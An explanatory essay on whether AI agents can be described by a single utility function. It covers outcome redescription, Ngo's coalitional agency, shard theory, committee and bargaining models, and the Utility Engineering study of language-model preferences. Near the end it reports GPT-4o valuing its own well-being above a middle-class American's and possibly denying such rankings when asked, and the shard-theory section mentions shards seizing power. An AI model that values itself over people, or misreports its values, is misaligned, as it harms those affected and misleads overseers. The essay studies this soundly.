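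Unfortunately, redescribing outcomes in this way can make any cycle of preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb who cares only about his returns, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences become transitive if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes. If such redescriptions are always allowed, no preferences can violate transitivity. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without limits on redescription the theory becomes empty, both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should.

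Broome replies that we may split an outcome in two only if the two versions differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, if staying at home really would be cowardly. Herb's Fiat shares bring the same return whichever alternative he turned down, so we can't split them, and his preferences are still cyclic.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains a drawback of this rule. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that a preference can be irrational only if it is inconsistent with other preferences or rests on a false belief, but Broome has to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves. It can also be hard to tell which differences count. Filipović supposes that Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb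 one, and asks whether that feeling justifies splitting the outcome in two. Filipović would rather give up splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. The philosopher James Dreier objected that a reason that would make an agent's choices rational may not be the agent's own reason for them.

An observer who only wants to predict an agent can adapt Broome's rule without judging which preferences are rational. She splits an outcome only for a difference that she can recognise in new cases before she sees the choice. Cowardice meets this condition, because if Maurice goes mountaineering to avoid being a coward, he should also accept a bungee jump rather than stay at home, but still turn down a dull weekend in Paris. The label "when the alternative is Volkswagen" doesn't help her predict what Herb will do if a broker offers him Toyota.

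Never splitting outcomes would also be a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that economists often avoid the problem by allowing preferences only over bundles of goods, which misrepresents people who care about anything else. One of the economist Amartya Sen's examples is a guest who takes the middle-sized slice of cake when there are three slices, but the smaller one when there are two. An observer who records only the size of her slice will think she is inconsistent, but she is politely taking the second-largest slice each time.

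An observer who adopts a reason for splitting outcomes has to apply it everywhere. Some theorists defend the Allais choices by treating $0 with regret as a different outcome from $0 without it. Baccelli and Mongin object that regret would affect other outcomes too. In the version given earlier, someone who chose the certain $2,400 might regret missing an extra $100 on tickets 2–34. Once the theorist includes every such regret, whether the defence works depends on how strong each one is.

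### One scale or four

Suppose an AI assistant chooses among ten outcomes, and lotteries over them, in four contexts: answering questions, writing code, drafting posts and booking travel. If an observer fits one utility function to all four contexts, it consists of ten numbers, one for each outcome. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so she has to estimate only eight of them. If she fits a separate function in each context, she has to estimate 4 × 8 = 32.

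She could instead keep one function and write the context into every outcome. She would then have 40 outcomes and 38 numbers to estimate, six more than for the four separate functions. The extra six relate the zero and unit in each of the other three contexts to those in the first. They determine, for example, whether the assistant would prefer a good result in coding or in travel booking, which matters if the assistant can influence what users ask for. In this case, by using a single function she gives a more complicated description of the assistant and makes a stronger claim about it.

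There are also options in between. If the observer suspects that context changes only how much the assistant cares about money, she can keep the shared function and add one number for each of the other three contexts, for a total of 11 numbers.

If outcomes are split by their alternatives, as in Herb's case, the description no longer rules out any choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so in one context an agent could choose between them in 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different patterns. Only about 3.6 million of these patterns, or one in ten million, follow from a ranking. But if "A when the alternative is B" is a separate outcome, there are 90 outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair, and every pattern fits some ranking. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, traces this way of judging a model, by the share of possible data sets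 it can explain, to the economist Reinhard Selten.

### Four tests of a description

The four separate functions will always fit the recorded choices at least as well as the shared one, because they have more numbers to adjust. The observer therefore needs evidence beyond a good fit to tell whether they describe the assistant better.

She can begin by fitting each description to some of the choices and predicting the rest. She can then compare the error rates with the 50% expected from tossing a coin and the lowest rate possible. If the assistant sometimes answers the same question differently, even the best possible predictor will make some errors, say 10%. A shared function that gets 15% wrong removes 35 of the 40 percentage points of avoidable error, or 87.5%. Four functions that get 13% wrong remove 92.5%. Liang calls this share a model's completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness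 axiom.

High accuracy is less impressive if the test cases are easy. Liang describes a simple model of how people play games that had predicted the results of existing experiments very well. She and the economist Drew Fudenberg trained an algorithm to look for games where the model might fail, and then had people play those games. The model predicted their choices poorly.

A good model should also be restrictive, because accurate predictions are weak evidence for a description that could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures a theory's flexibility by generating hypothetical data at random and checking how closely the theory can fit them. A theory scores 0 if it can fit any data and 1 if it does no better than a crude baseline. According to Liang, a popular version of prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge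 probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two possible prizes. Its close fit to people's choices between such lotteries may just reflect its flexibility.

The four separate functions can match every pattern that the shared function can, because the shared function is the special case in which all four agree. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) shows that when one theory is a special case of another, the form of the more general theory never makes it more restrictive. The general theory can still rule out more if it also specifies which values its numbers are likely to take, for instance by predicting that the four functions will differ only slightly. Without such a prediction, the observer in this example has gained two percentage points of accuracy by adding 24 numbers. That could be worthwhile if the corrected errors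 involve deleting a user's files, but may not be if they involve the wording of a post.

Predicting choices in a new situation is harder than predicting new choices in a familiar one. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares how well expected-utility theory, prospect theory and two machine-learning algorithms predict the value people place on lotteries. The algorithms did slightly better within most groups of subjects. The researchers then fitted each method to some groups and used it to predict valuations in others. On a scale where 1 is roughly the lowest achievable error, the middle 90% of prospect theory's errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62, while one algorithm's ran from 1.02 to 6.42. Liang explains that the economic theories had the advantage when the new groups faced different lotteries from the old ones.

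The observer can test whether one utility function works across contexts by fitting it to the assistant's choices in three contexts and predicting its choices in the fourth. If the shared function predicts nearly as well there as one fitted to the fourth context, she has little reason to keep separate functions. If it predicts badly, she has evidence that the assistant's preferences depend on context. But she can't use four separate functions to predict choices in a fifth context until she adds a rule for how context changes preferences.

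A description can pass all these tests and still be wrong about what will happen when someone intervenes. Liang notes that a model which identifies the causes of economic development is more useful than one which only predicts which countries will escape poverty, because governments can act on those causes. With an AI agent, an intervention could be a change to its instructions. In the Reddit experiment, an experimenter could state the user's expectations and keep them the same in every task. If Claude was only adapting to what it thought the user expected, its answers should then differ less between tasks. If it has a separate ranking for Reddit posts, most of the difference should remain.

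Researchers can also learn something about what an agent consists of by changing its internals. The two flower-delivery programs always choose the same courier, but only one stores utilities. If a programmer lowers its utility for a late bouquet from 0.7 to 0.2, its choice will change for every set of delivery odds where the new value changes which courier has the higher expected utility. The other program uses a lookup table with no utilities to change, and editing one entry affects only one case.

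## Agents made up of partial models

Besides a stored utility function or a lookup table, an agent might contain several world-models, each covering part of its surroundings and each with its own goals attached. Some critics of the single utility function think that any agent capable of dealing with a complicated world has to be like this. Their argument goes as follows:

1. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete model of it, so it must use partial models.
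2. It frames its goals in the terms of those partial models.
3. Some of the models share no set of outcomes.
4. A utility function needs a single set of outcomes, so no utility function can cover all the agent's goals.

A robot with *n* bits of memory can be in 2*ⁿ* different states. The world contains that memory and at least one other thing that can vary, so it has at least twice as many states, and the robot can't represent each one separately. The robot's world-model must therefore leave something out, but a single partial model may still be enough. A thermostat, for example, works with one model that represents only the temperature.

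The argument therefore also depends on how much computation a merged model would need. A delivery robot might plan its route with a street map and control its wheels with equations for friction and balance. A single simulation of the whole city, including every wheel, would do both jobs but run far too slowly to be useful.

The second step matters when an agent changes its mind about what exists. Suppose eighteenth-century chemists had built a machine to keep phlogiston out of the air in a mine. If the machine then adopted the oxygen theory, its goal would refer to nothing. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. The machine could pump in oxygen instead, which does roughly what removing phlogiston was supposed to do. But a utility function that assigned numbers only to amounts of phlogiston would not rank this above doing nothing.

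The third step is the weakest. Suppose an assistant has one world-model of a program it is editing, in which the tests pass or fail, and another of its user, who is satisfied, confused or annoyed. The two models share no outcomes, but we can pair each outcome in one with each outcome in the other and give each of the six combinations a number. But if nothing in the assistant compares passing tests and an annoyed user with failing tests and a satisfied one, its preferences are incomplete.

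An outside observer can draw up her own list of outcomes, such as files lost and hours saved, instead of using the assistant's, and fit a utility function to the assistant's choices. The composition argument is no reason to expect a bad fit, though it does suggest that the assistant may contain nothing that corresponds to the utilities she assigns.

### Models that are true to a degree

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has developed the fullest version of this view in three essays. In the first, he argues against Bayesianism as an account of ideal reasoning. Bayesians assume that every statement they give a probability to is either true or false, but Ngo thinks many useful statements are somewhere in between. He borrows an example from the writer David Chapman, in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and another answers that there is, in the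 cells of the eggplant.

Ngo would rather judge a whole model than its separate statements. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, but together these statements imply that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo avoids this conclusion by treating the geometry as a fact about the spherical model and asking separately how well that model fits the Earth. It fits well enough for astronomical calculations, but not for deciding where to ski.

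On this view, Bayesian reasoning works in the special case where someone has already listed the hypotheses and exactly one is true, but most scientific work goes into building the hypotheses. Ngo admits he cannot define a degree of truth. If he is right, though, an agent can't combine its world-models just by averaging them, weighted by how likely each is to be true.

John Wentworth, who also took part in the debate about money pumps, replied that Bayesians can handle vagueness and context. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the relevant question is how many metres off they might be, not to what degree the statement is true. When a word has several possible meanings, a Bayesian can be uncertain about which one the speaker intended, and may remain partly uncertain even after learning every physical fact about the speaker.

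Ngo objected that vagueness does not follow the laws of probability. If Wentworth is 80% confident that the Earth is a sphere, and certain that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, he must be at least 80% confident that this is true of the Earth, which it plainly isn't. But Wentworth could answer that the 80% applies to a loose sense of "sphere", and that the statement about spheres is only roughly true in that sense.

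Abram Demski, who studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, questioned the move from statements to models because a computer program can be a model, and we can describe it completely with statements such as "the 37th bit is a 1". He also thought that people can in principle translate statements whose meaning depends on context into a language where meaning does not depend on context. He defends degrees of truth for sentences that refer to themselves, but he agreed with Wentworth that a solution to Ngo's problems would probably look Bayesian.

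Ngo replied that statements about a model can be exact, but the claim that it fits some complicated part of reality almost never is. He acknowledged a tension in this position. Once we know which parts of a model correspond to which parts of the world, we can say that a real quantity approximately equals a variable in the model, which is an ordinary statement about the world. A Bayesian could use such statements to compare an agent's world-models wherever they predict the same quantity. But translating models into these statements takes effort, and an agent with limited computation may never do it. Ngo's case is stronger as an account of how real agents reason than as a proof that no single set of probabilities could describe them.

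### Coalitions and the regress objection

In his second essay, Ngo proposes a theory he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that have their own beliefs and goals and have to cooperate. He wants the theory to be scale-free, so that the same principles apply to part of a mind, a whole mind, a company and a country.

Ngo thinks this structure protects an agent from its own mistakes. Suppose one part of an agent produces a clever and convoluted plan. Another part cannot follow the reasoning, but has learned from experience that plans like this tend to fail. Ngo wants the second part to be able to object without first translating its reasons into the first part's terms. If the agent merged the two parts' concepts into one scheme, it might lose considerations that only one part had noticed.

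Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of ideal agents, objected that if every agent consists of smaller agents, then so do those smaller agents, and the division never ends. Some useful agents also have no such parts. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, so its beliefs and its goal are clearly separate.

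Ngo answered that the division ends at parts whose jobs are so simple that they don't need to form new concepts. One such part might have the job of picking up a cup within the next second, and he is willing to describe it as a utility maximiser that gets 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. This stops the regress, but it makes small utility functions the building blocks of the theory. Ngo's claim is also limited to agents that have to invent concepts to cope with a wide range of problems, which excludes a chess program because it never needs new concepts.

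Wyeth also pointed to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some keep it afloat, some sting and some digest. They work together so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour by treating it as one animal. Similarly, an AI could be a coalition inside but look like a single expected-utility maximiser from outside. Ngo expects coalitions to behave differently from such maximisers until they become extraordinarily good at planning, but he accepts that the theory needs much more mathematics before anyone can use it to predict how. Wyeth has since become less confident in Bayesianism, though he still doubts that coalitions are the right replacement.

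### Goals that are local but deep

Ngo's third essay, *On Goal-Models*, applies the idea of partial models to goals. A goal-model is like a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they typically score every possible world on a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how every part of a cathedral should fit together without being able to say how much worse another cathedral would be, or which gambles between two cathedrals she would accept.

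She can still work towards her ideal by correcting whatever is furthest from it. Ngo compares this to a rocket locked on to its target, which keeps checking whether it is on course and adjusts if it isn't. The rocket never has to calculate how bad it would be to miss by a mile to the left.

This works best when the agent is close to its goal. A chief executive can steer a company from month to month, but a school student who hopes to become one has to choose between very different plans, and expected utility seems better suited to that choice. Ngo suggests that people choose by protecting an idea of who they are, such as "I'm successful", and picking the plans that fit it. But a student who thinks of herself as both successful and kind may find that each plan fits only one of these ideas, so she still has to compare the plans some other way.

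The essay also considers how partial world-models that disagree could produce a single prediction. One candidate is the probabilistic dependency graph, a network whose parts may contradict each other. The agent adopts whichever set of probabilities conflicts least with the parts overall. For example, if one part gives rain a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, and the agent trusts them equally, the standard measure of conflict is lowest at about 0.38. Ngo is wary of any measure that covers the whole network, and would prefer a method that resolves most disagreements locally.

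One commenter on *On Goal-Models* pointed out that AI researchers have built agents that use a goal without a utility function. A decision transformer learns to predict players' moves from recorded games. To make it play, a programmer specifies that the player will win, and it makes the move it predicts such a player would make. This works fairly well, but it does not reliably pick the best move. Suppose players choose a common move 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose a rare move 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Of the winning players, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or about 83%, made the common move, so the decision transformer usually makes it too, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would always make the rare one.

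Another commenter thought that goal-models would help in an ontological crisis. If the machine in the mine also represented that phlogiston mattered because miners could not breathe air full of it, it could work out a replacement goal. The commenter also said that an agent can sometimes extract a preference ranking or a set of utility functions from a goal-model, at least for the part of the world where it is about to act. A goal-model and a utility function can therefore describe the same agent, and Ngo's proposal is mainly about which one the agent starts from.

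### Fragmented beliefs

Philosophers described minds as collections of parts long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1982 David Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs contradict each other, but Lewis did not believe everything that follows from a contradiction. His explanation was that his beliefs came in fragments. Each fragment was consistent and guided him in different situations, and he never put them together. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar account in the 1980s.

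Andy Egan later argued that fragmentation can be useful for a creature that forms some of its beliefs unreliably. If people automatically believe much of what they see or hear, it is better for a false belief to affect only part of what they do. Ngo gives a similar reason for letting one part of an agent object to another part's plan.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed a decision theory for fragmented agents. One of their examples is someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt", but says yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" is one. She can use what she knows to answer that question but not to come up with the word herself. Elga and Rayo represent her by a family of probability functions, one for each kind of choice, and she maximises expected utility using the function for the choice she faces.

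Their theory exposes a gap in the composition argument. An agent can have many partial world-models and still have one utility function, if it wants the same things whichever model it uses. Lewis may have consulted one fragment when driving and another when catching a train, but in both cases he wanted to get where he was going. To show that an agent's goals are fragmented too, a critic needs evidence about the goals themselves.

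### Shard theory

Proponents of shard theory look for that evidence in how people and neural networks learn. Daniel Filan interviewed one of the theory's developers, Quintin Pope, for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. The interview contrasts a picture of superhuman AI as a ruthless, coherent utility optimiser with a picture of it as a mishmash of desires that different situations activate. A shard is one of those desires, or more exactly an influence on decisions that operates only in certain contexts.

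Pope and his collaborator Alex Turner give the example of a baby whose brain produces a reward signal when it drinks juice. The baby first learns to grab juice it can see. Later it happens to turn round, sees some juice and drinks it, and so learns to turn round when it expects juice behind it. This learning forms a juice shard, which makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that lead to juice. Other rewards produce other shards, such as one for being near friendly adults. If both shards are active, their influences add up or compete, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding for plans.

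*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses that the researcher Lawrence Chan attributed to the theory. One is that shards mostly care about things in the agent's world-model, such as juice, rather than about sensations or reward. Another is that the shards most like agents will seize power from the rest. An agent made of shards might therefore not stay divided.

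Ngo has criticised shard theory for adding little to many machine-learning researchers' existing assumption that a neural network is a set of rules of thumb. He agrees that agents start out that way, but he thinks shard theorists are so keen to reject the expected-utility maximiser that they neglect the interesting question of how simple rules combine into parts that plan and pursue goals. Another critic complained that the theory doesn't explain how simple reflexes develop into shards that negotiate like rational agents. Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap.

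Turner pointed to experimental evidence for shards. He and his colleagues studied a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They also found numbers inside the network that corresponded to the cheese's location, and could draw the mouse to another place by changing one of them. This is evidence about the network's internal structure, but the network is tiny, and its two goals concern places in the same maze.

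That last point applies to shard theory in general. Turner doubts that even advanced shards will have private world-models. If shards share a world-model, they also share a set of outcomes, so one utility function could in principle rank everything they care about. Shard theory therefore supports the claim that goals depend on context, but not the third step of the composition argument.

### A committee that acts only when unanimous

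An agent's parts may disagree whether or not they share outcomes. The simplest case is a committee of two members, each with coherent preferences. The committee prefers one option to another only if both members do. The members' utilities for three options are as follows.

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A−, slightly worse than A | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The first member prefers A to B and the second prefers B to A, so the committee prefers neither. Both members prefer A to A−, but the first still prefers A− to B, by 2.8 to 1, so the committee has no preference between A− and B either. It therefore has a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

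Economists have proved that any agent whose preferences are incomplete but otherwise orderly behaves like a committee that must agree unanimously. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. They showed that preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If one function is enough, the preferences are complete and the result is the original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

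The theorem does not justify treating the functions as parts of the agent. Suppose a third member joins the committee, who assigns each option the average of the other two members' utilities. Her utilities are then 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.85 for A−. She agrees with the first two members whenever they agree with each other, so the committee's preferences stay the same. A committee of two, three or a thousand members could have these preferences, so an observer cannot count an agent's parts by counting the functions she needs to describe it.

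The theorem also requires every function in the set to cover the same outcomes. It describes an agent whose parts rank those outcomes differently, but not one whose parts have no outcomes in common. To apply the theorem to that kind of agent, we first have to construct combined outcomes, as we did for the assistant with its program and its user.

### Acting one way at a time

The main reply to all these accounts is that an agent has one body, or one stream of output, and can only do one thing at a time. When its parts would produce different actions, something has to reconcile them, and a defender of the single utility function can say that the function describes the reconciled whole.

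Something has to settle each choice, but the choices need not fit a utility function. Suppose the committee keeps what it has unless both members want to change. It refuses to swap A for B or B for A, so a utility function that fits both refusals must give A and B the same number. It also refuses to swap B for A− or A− for B, so those two must be equal as well. A and A− would then be equal, although both members strictly prefer A. An agent can also act without a complete ranking if it follows Thornley's rule of never taking anything worse than an option it has turned down.

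### Harsanyi's theorem

Defenders sometimes appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He considered a group whose members have coherent preferences over lotteries, and assumed that the group's own preferences are coherent too. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, apart from a constant that makes no difference:

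*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂

The committee example shows why. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for the first member and the same for the second, both members are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the two members' utilities. A coin toss between A and B is worth 2 to each member, halfway between 3 and 1. Because the group maximises expected utility, the toss must also be halfway between A and B for the group. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the group's utility must be linear in the members' utilities, which makes it a weighted sum.

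With equal weights, A and B both score 4 and A− scores 3.7, so B now beats A− and the gap has closed. If the first member counts double, A scores 7, B scores 5 and A− scores 6.5, so A− beats B. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are right, and because each member's scale is arbitrary, even "equal" has no neutral meaning. A weighted sum also gives members a reason to exaggerate, since the second member could get B by reporting a utility of 30 for it. Ngo looks for ways of combining an agent's parts that don't reward lying.

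A more serious problem for defenders is that Harsanyi assumed the group has coherent preferences. His theorem describes the utility function an agent would have if its parts had merged into an expected-utility maximiser, but it gives no reason to think they must merge.

It also assumes that the members assign the same probabilities, which partial world-models often won't. Suppose a plan will lead to either X or Y. The first member assigns X a utility of 10 and a probability of 90%, and Y a utility of 0. The second assigns Y a utility of 10 and a probability of 90%, and X a utility of 0. Both assign doing nothing a utility of 6. The plan has an expected utility of 9 for each member, so both prefer it. But a group that adds their utilities with equal weights scores X and Y at 10 each and doing nothing at 12, so it rejects the plan whatever probability it assigns to X. In the 1990s the economist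 Philippe Mongin proved more generally that if members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that always respects their unanimous preferences can maximise expected utility only by letting one member decide everything, and in some cases even that doesn't work.

### Bargaining, voting and taking turns

Parts that disagree could bargain instead. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, the members choose the option that maximises the product of their gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose two members each get 0 without an agreement, while option A gives them 3 and 1 and option B gives them 1 and 3. A and B each score 3, but a coin toss between them gives each member an expected gain of 2 and scores 4, so the committee prefers the toss to either option for certain. This violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, because an expected-utility maximiser values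 the toss at the average of A and B and so can't prefer it to both.

Wyeth suspects that such coalitions are unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random and adopt the leader's utility function. Ngo replied that this would usually be a bad deal for everyone. Suppose there is also a compromise worth 2.5 to each member. A random leader would choose A or B instead, which gives each member an average of only 2.

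Voting need not produce a utility function either, since majorities can prefer options in a cycle, as they did on the company board. If the committee members take turns instead, they might choose A on Mondays and B on Tuesdays. No utility function over A and B fits both choices, but one over whole weeks could, if it ranked a mixed week above a week of only A or only B. Whether turn-taking counts as having a single utility function depends on which outcomes the observer chose beforehand to rank.

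Defenders can still argue that bargaining over each choice separately is wasteful. Suppose the committee first chooses between A and B, and later between E and F. E is worth 6 to the first member and nothing to the second, while F is worth nothing to the first and 2 to the second. Nash's solution is to toss a coin each time. The first member then expects 2 + 3 = 5 in total, and the second expects 2 + 1 = 3. If they had instead agreed in advance to take B and then E, the first would have got 1 + 6 = 7, which is 2 more, and the second would still have got 3 + 0 = 3.

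This example reflects a general result. Suppose members with the same beliefs agree in advance on one plan covering every choice they will face, and no other plan would be better for one of them without being worse for another. Their plan then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with the same weights for every choice. An agent whose parts could make and keep such an agreement would act as if it had one utility function. But the parts would have to foresee their choices and describe the results in terms they all understood. In Ngo's example, the part that distrusts the convoluted plan can't explain why to the part that made it.

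If an agent's members have different beliefs, even an ideal agreement between them doesn't keep the weights on their utilities fixed. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that the members should in effect bet on their disagreements, so that those who predict well gain influence. Suppose two members start with equal weights, and an event occurs that the first had given a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The first member's utilities then count four times as much as the second's.

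## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

An observer can record an agent's choices and check whether one utility function predicts them, whatever the agent consists of. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this for 23 language models and concluded that such systems already have values of their own. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the researchers asked, how they turned the answers into utilities, and what those utilities predicted.

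### Asking for choices

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some happen to "you", such as receiving a kayak or $500,000, or spending three hours translating legal documents. Others happen to the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact, and a few concern AI, such as AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers showed the language model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter.

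The question described the outcomes as observations about the state of the world, so an answer can depend on what the language model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that if the model believes doctors can already cure cancer, it may assign low utility to news of a cure. Its choices reflect both its beliefs and its goals, as with Levine's pizza drone.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and some tend to pick whichever option comes first. The researchers therefore asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options for half of the repeats. If a model picks the kayak in 18 of the 20 answers, its choice rate for the kayak in that pair is 90%.

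Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about in practice, so the researchers used 8,965 of them, about 7%. They began by putting every outcome in two random pairs and fitting provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches, refitting after each one, and chose mainly pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions so far. This reduces the number of questions needed, because asking whether a language model prefers $500,000 to $10 reveals little. Each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs on average.

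### From choice rates to utilities

A simple ranking can't represent a choice rate of 80%, since it implies that the agent always picks the higher outcome. Mazeika and colleagues used a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. A Thurstonian fit assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ (its standard deviation). The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

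P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so it is 50% when *z* is 0 and about 84% when *z* is 1. A computer adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted choice rates match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator is then √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, for every pair.

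| Pair | Gap between means | Gap divided by 0.71 | Predicted choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 1.13 | 87% |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.85 | 80% |
| A over C | 1.4 | 1.98 | 98% |

The last line is a prediction. An observer who has asked only about A and B, and about B and C, can work out the gaps of 0.8 and 0.6 from the two choice rates. The gap between A and C must be their sum, so the agent should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it instead chose A only 60% of the time, or usually chose C and so completed a cycle like the car buyer's, no set of means could match all three rates.

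The real fit is more flexible than this because it can give each outcome a different spread. If B had a very wide spread, the predicted rate for A over C would rise towards 100%, and if A and B had very narrow spreads, it could fall to about 80%. But no combination of spreads can take it below the lower of the other two rates, so a rate of 60% would still contradict the fit. The spreads also can't be set to suit just one pair, because each outcome has two adjustable numbers that have to suit all of the roughly 36 pairs in which it appears.

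### How well the fit predicted new choices

The researchers tested each utility fit on randomly drawn pairs that they had not used in the fitting. The fit for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of these choices correctly. They also ran the procedure on a program that answered A or B at random, and that fit predicted only 50.3% correctly, so the method did not find a ranking where none existed.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which is a weaker condition than the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Because the language model had to answer A or B, the researchers measured completeness by its decisiveness, the share of its answers to a question that favoured the same outcome. This share averaged 90.3% for GPT-4o, or about 18 answers out of 20. It averaged 58.7% for the random program, since 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to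 ten. To measure transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability that the choices formed a cycle, which was about 2.5% for GPT-4o and about 33% for the random program.

The 92.0% is the share of held-out questions on which the fit favoured the outcome that GPT-4o chose more often. In the example above, a prediction of 98% for A over C would count as correct even if the agent chose A only 60% of the time. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o's majority answers mostly follow one ranking, but not that its choice rates follow Thurstone's formula.

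Many random pairs are also easy to predict, since almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid impact. But some of the remaining 8% may be impossible to predict, because if GPT-4o has no preference between two outcomes, chance will usually still produce a small majority for one of them.

All the language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and found a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%. However, they fitted religions, animal species, countries and policies separately instead of putting them all on one scale.

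### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely noticed results concern how language models value different people. The researchers asked about outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", where *X* might be lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each *X*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

An exchange rate is the ratio between two amounts that have the same utility. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 1.15 lower for the United States. ln(*N*) then has to be 2.3 higher for the United States to make up the difference, so ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. They also found that the model valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, though it may deny ranking people's lives this way when asked directly.

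These rates don't depend on a choice of zero point, because they only match amounts that are equally good. But they are sensitive to small errors, because the curve is logarithmic. Halving the difference in *b* would lower the exchange rate from 10 to about 3.

### Lotteries and means to an end

The fitted means give the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. These gaps are based on how reliably the language model picks one outcome over another. They may differ from the gaps in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which are based on the risks an agent would take. In the earlier example, B lies 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of the way from C to A. If the means are also utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, the agent should be indifferent between B and a lottery with about a 43% chance of A and a 57% chance of C. But an agent that dislikes risk could always choose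 B over that lottery and still choose between A, B and C at the rates in the table.

Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the language model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. For instance, the average for the lottery over A and C is 0.2, so if its fitted utility were −0.1, the error would be 0.3. They also tried uncertain events without stated probabilities, comparing the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average over individual candidates.

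In both tests, the average error was smaller for more capable language models. The two tests measure the gaps in the fit independently, so their partial agreement is evidence that the gaps are meaningful. But Mazeika and colleagues report the result as a trend and give no separate figure for GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it how close GPT-4o or any other language model comes to maximising expected utility.

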